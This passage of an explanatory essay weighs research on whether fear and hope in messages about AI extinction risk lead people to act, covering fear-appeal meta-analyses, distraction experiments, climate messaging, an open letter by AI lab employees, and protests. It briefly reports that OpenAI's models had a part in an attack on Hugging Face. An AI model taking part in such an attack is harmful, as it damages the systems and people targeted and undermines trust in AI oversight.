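| Would the action work? | The message suggests none | Inspectors could halt projects, and calls have changed votes |
| Could I do it? | The message suggests nothing to do | Yes, in three minutes |
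| What the model predicts | She puts the message out of her mind | She calls |

The second message was easy to write because its facts are invented. Unlike a doctor who tells patients that a vaccine prevents tetanus, a campaigner can't truthfully promise that a phone call will pass a bill, or that the bill would prevent extinction. Readers who notice this may respond to the second message much as they would to the first.

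### What experiments on fear have found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles, covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 participants. Each study compared people who saw a frightening message with people who saw a milder one or none. On average, those who saw the frightening message were 0.29 standard deviations closer to the recommended attitudes, intentions and behaviour. This effect is real but not large. The median person shown a frightening message would be more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

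Messages that assured people they could do something about the danger had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 versus 0.21). This supports the model's prediction that efficacy matters. But messages without that assurance still worked a little on average, rather than backfiring. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no condition under which fear appeals reliably did harm.

Many people expect frightening messages to backfire, and one of the studies, on bulimia, gives some support for this. Its message did much better than the comparison when it told people that getting help would be easy, but worse when it told them it would be hard. However, each of those comparisons involved only 22 people. The textbook chapter *Fear Appeals* still advises against frightening people who feel unable to act, citing a stricter 2013 review by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues. That review counted only studies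 that measured behaviour and varied both threat and efficacy. Very few studies did, so the 2015 result doesn't rule out that frightening messages could make people who feel helpless less likely to act.

Very frightening messages did no better than moderately frightening ones in 21 samples that allowed the comparison. A campaigner who has already convinced readers that AI could kill millions may therefore gain nothing by describing the deaths in more detail.

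*Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) examined the two kinds of assurance separately, using 158 comparisons that partly overlapped with those in the earlier analysis. Fear appeals had an effect of 0.35 when they included assurance that the action works and 0.18 when they didn't. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no clear difference. If this holds for AI, the phone number in the second message matters less than the evidence that calls change votes, which a campaigner will find hardest to supply.

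The topic also seemed to matter. In this analysis, fear appeals about cancer had an effect of 0.55, compared with only 0.06 for those about the environment or society, perhaps because a cancer test protects the person who takes it, whereas nobody can stop pollution alone. AI seems more like pollution in this respect. However, only 11 comparisons were about the environment or society, and Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted changes in attitude, found an effect of 0.24 for that category.

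Messages also change what people think more easily than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found stronger effects on attitudes than on intentions. Only one of the studies checked whether people got vaccinated, and its fear appeal made no difference.

### Do warnings of extinction hide other harms?

Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna worry that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. They randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms such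 as bias and misinformation, or benefits. The fourth read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in content.

People who read about existential risks rated AI about a quarter of a point more capable of causing them on a five-point scale. They did not consistently become less concerned about immediate harms. In the second experiment, they rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, they rated it slightly higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance. All groups considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

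This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effects of years of alarming coverage, and it doesn't show whether the headlines moved anyone to act. Participants in one experiment could sign a petition, but the article reports only their ratings of risks and benefits.

Existential warnings could distract institutions even if they don't distract individuals. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a government that spends its whole AI budget on studying superintelligence has no money left to inspect welfare algorithms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point, noting that the experiments don't show how such warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

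### Which warnings about AI mobilize people?

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages about several dangers of AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. The researchers work for organizations that campaign or advise on AI policy, and they take the risk of extinction seriously, so they would presumably have preferred a different result.

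They offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers that have no connection to their own lives. The explanation about death has weak support. It comes from terror management theory, which makes several predictions about when fear appeals that mention death should work better or worse. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three of these predictions and confirmed none.

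Witte's model may explain the ranking more simply. A father who reads that chatbots can harm teenagers knows that his daughter uses one, and he can take it away. If he reads that a superintelligence may kill everyone, he can't picture it happening to his family and has no similar way to protect them. The two messages differ in whether they mention extinction, how personal the threat seems, and whether he can act. The ranking alone can't show which difference matters.

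Trippenbach and colleagues recommend that campaigners talk about jobs and children to make AI a bigger political issue, which they think would also increase demand for rules against the worst risks. That might work, but politicians could satisfy worried parents with an age limit for chatbots, which would do nothing to slow the development of superintelligence. Campaigners would also have to consider whether it is honest to win support by talking about one danger when another concerns them more.

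People have sometimes mobilized against the threat of extinction. The researchers mention *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that influenced public opinion and policy. They argue that nuclear war was easier to imagine because people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. If they are right, disasters caused by AI could gradually make warnings about it more persuasive. They ran their test before the attack on Hugging Face and the alarm of September 2026, so existential warnings might persuade more people now.

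### Lessons from climate change

Researchers have studied gloomy and hopeful messages about the climate for much longer than messages about superintelligence. In 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues published an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries that compared eleven ways of encouraging climate action. A gloomy message about the consequences of climate change increased information sharing on social media the most, by about 12%. None of the eleven made people do more of a tedious task that would get trees planted, and several made them do less.

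If the same pattern holds for AI, alarming posts would spread widely, but few of the people who share them would do anything more demanding. That would fit the week of Coxon's warning, when posts reached an enormous audience and there were far fewer signs of demanding action. Sharing can still matter if a friend's post finally gets someone to a protest, but the experiment could not track such effects.

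Some of these findings may not apply to messages about AI. Most people had made up their minds about climate change long before the experiment, whereas many have barely thought about superintelligence, so a message about AI might change more minds. But people have fewer obvious ways to act on AI than on the climate, so a message would first have to tell them what they can do.

### What frightened people have done

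In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the automation of AI research. They warned of "a real risk" that AI's abilities would grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace that progress deliberately. They published the letter about a week after OpenAI disclosed its models' part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026).

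The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that the letter asks only for the ability to slow down, and that the signatories disagree about whether anyone should. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

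In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the letter, says it succeeded partly because it doesn't spell out the threat to human existence and avoids words such as "pause" and "shutdown". This allowed people with quite different fears to sign it.

Witte's model fits the letter well. Its readers worked on the technology, so they did not need convincing that the danger was real. The request was specific, and they had reason to think a statement by a thousand insiders, including the chief scientist of OpenAI and the head of Anthropic, would get attention. Signing was also a single act, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals work about twice as well for single acts as for repeated ones. But signing took little effort and was fairly safe for people whose bosses had signed. Some may have signed to please colleagues, or because they thought rules would help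 their company. The letter shows that a carefully worded warning can gather many signatures, but not how much fear contributed.

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet did the same outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted DeepMind's chief executive to promise that the company would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies agreed to stop too. He ended his strike after about a week for medical reasons. Sheremet stopped after a little over two weeks and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company met their demands.

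High response efficacy does not easily explain the hunger strikes, since few observers would have given them much chance of success. The strikers may have been more hopeful than the observers, or they may have thought that someone ought to object however small the chance. Witte's model describes how audiences respond on average, and a few unusually committed people can differ greatly from the average.

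Other campaigners have marched outside AI companies. Police in San Francisco have arrested members of the group Stop AI for blocking the entrance to OpenAI's office. These protests have usually drawn dozens of people, even though millions of people fear extinction, according to polls.

Fear could also drive a very small number of people to violence. In November 2025, Wired reported that OpenAI had told its San Francisco staff to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a group that says it is committed to nonviolence. A single allegation is weak evidence about how extinction warnings affect people, but experiments on messages would not reveal this danger even if it were real. If one reader in a million responded to a warning by planning an attack, an experiment with 10,000 participants would almost certainly include no such reader, while a warning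 that reached 300 million people would reach about 300 of them.

People who think the warning is true may still state it, even if a few listeners respond with violence. Doctors warn the public about epidemics even though a few people attack strangers they blame for the disease. But the risk of violence is a good reason for campaigners to condemn it clearly and to offer frightened people something peaceful and useful to do.

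### Why most frightened people change little

In the 2026 survey of American voters, about a quarter thought AI was likely to cause human extinction but did not name it among their two most important issues. There are at least four possible reasons why people who believe this do so little about it, and they require different remedies.

**They think nothing they do would help.** Witte's model suggests this explanation, and the experiments on efficacy support it. But people can also believe that a law would work and still see no point in making a phone call, since theirs would be one of thousands and the law, if passed, would protect them whether they called or not. Unlike someone who skips a cancer test and loses its protection, a person who skips a protest loses nothing if enough others go. They could take the danger completely seriously and still leave the protest to others.

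**The danger seems far away.** A student who expects superintelligence in 2060 can reasonably finish her exams before doing anything about it. In the climate experiment, making the problem seem closer strengthened people's belief in it the most, but only by about 2%.

Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, in which respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

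**They don't believe it very deeply.** People can agree with a pollster that extinction is likely without having thought through what that would mean. Hoes and Gilardi found a hint of this. Participants rated how significant each outcome would be if it happened, and gave existential risks about the same rating as immediate harms. It is hard to see how anyone who had pictured the death of every human being could consider it no more significant than biased software. The rating scale may partly explain the result, since it ends at ten and leaves no room above the score people give a serious but ordinary harm.

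There is also a more general reason why feelings may not lead to action. *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, an analysis of road safety experiments, cites psychologists who think that emotions mostly change what goes on in people's minds and don't directly cause behaviour. A driver who frightens himself by taking a bend too fast may learn to brake earlier next time. People can't learn from extinction in this way, because nobody survives it. They might learn from smaller accidents, as the employees who signed the letter a week after OpenAI's disclosure may have done.

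Researchers could separate these explanations by removing one obstacle at a time. For example, they could frighten two groups equally, then offer only one of them an easy action with good evidence that it works. If many more people in that group acted, low efficacy would have been the main obstacle. If hardly anyone in either group acted, shallow belief or competing worries would be better explanations. The experiment would have to be large because few people act. To have a good chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of people who call a senator, it would need about 2,300 participants in each group. That may be one reason researchers often ask people how they feel instead of measuring what they do.

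### Does hope make people complacent?

People who warn about AI sometimes complain that hopeful messages make the public complacent. In Witte's terms, a hopeful message could do this by making the threat look smaller. If an executive promises that AI will be safe and cure cancer, for example, listeners may see no reason to act. But a hopeful message could also make action look more worthwhile without making the threat look smaller, as when a campaigner says that governments have banned dangerous technologies before and could do it again.

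Climate research links hope to both weaker and stronger motivation to act. In a 2016 study by Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding, people who read good news about progress in limiting carbon emissions felt less distress and saw less risk than those who read bad news, and these reactions went with weaker motivation to reduce emissions. In a 2019 survey of Americans by Jennifer Marlon and colleagues, those whose hope rested on people's ability to solve the problem were more willing to take political action, while those who hoped God or nature would take care of it were less willing. The survey can't show which came first, since people who already campaign may become more hopeful about what campaigns can do.

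Some hopeful messages plausibly make people complacent, but this is unproven for messages about AI. Critics who demand evidence that warnings move people to act should demand equally good evidence that hope stops them. A study designed like Hoes and Gilardi's, in which one group read only about AI's benefits, could provide some of that evidence. Researchers could follow such a group for a month and count how many people wrote to a politician or joined a campaign.

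The people with the greatest hopes for AI also act on them. Many work long hours to build it, and Marc Andreessen wrote his manifesto to make others build faster. Critics who fear superintelligence may wish these people were less driven. They object to hope that makes people careless about the danger, however hard those people work.

A message can also combine hope and fear. *Pacing the Frontier* opens with the statement that AI "could help create a dramatically better future" before turning to the danger. An employee who had spent ten years working towards that future could sign the letter without disowning his work, which would have been much harder if it had opened with a warning that AI could kill everyone.
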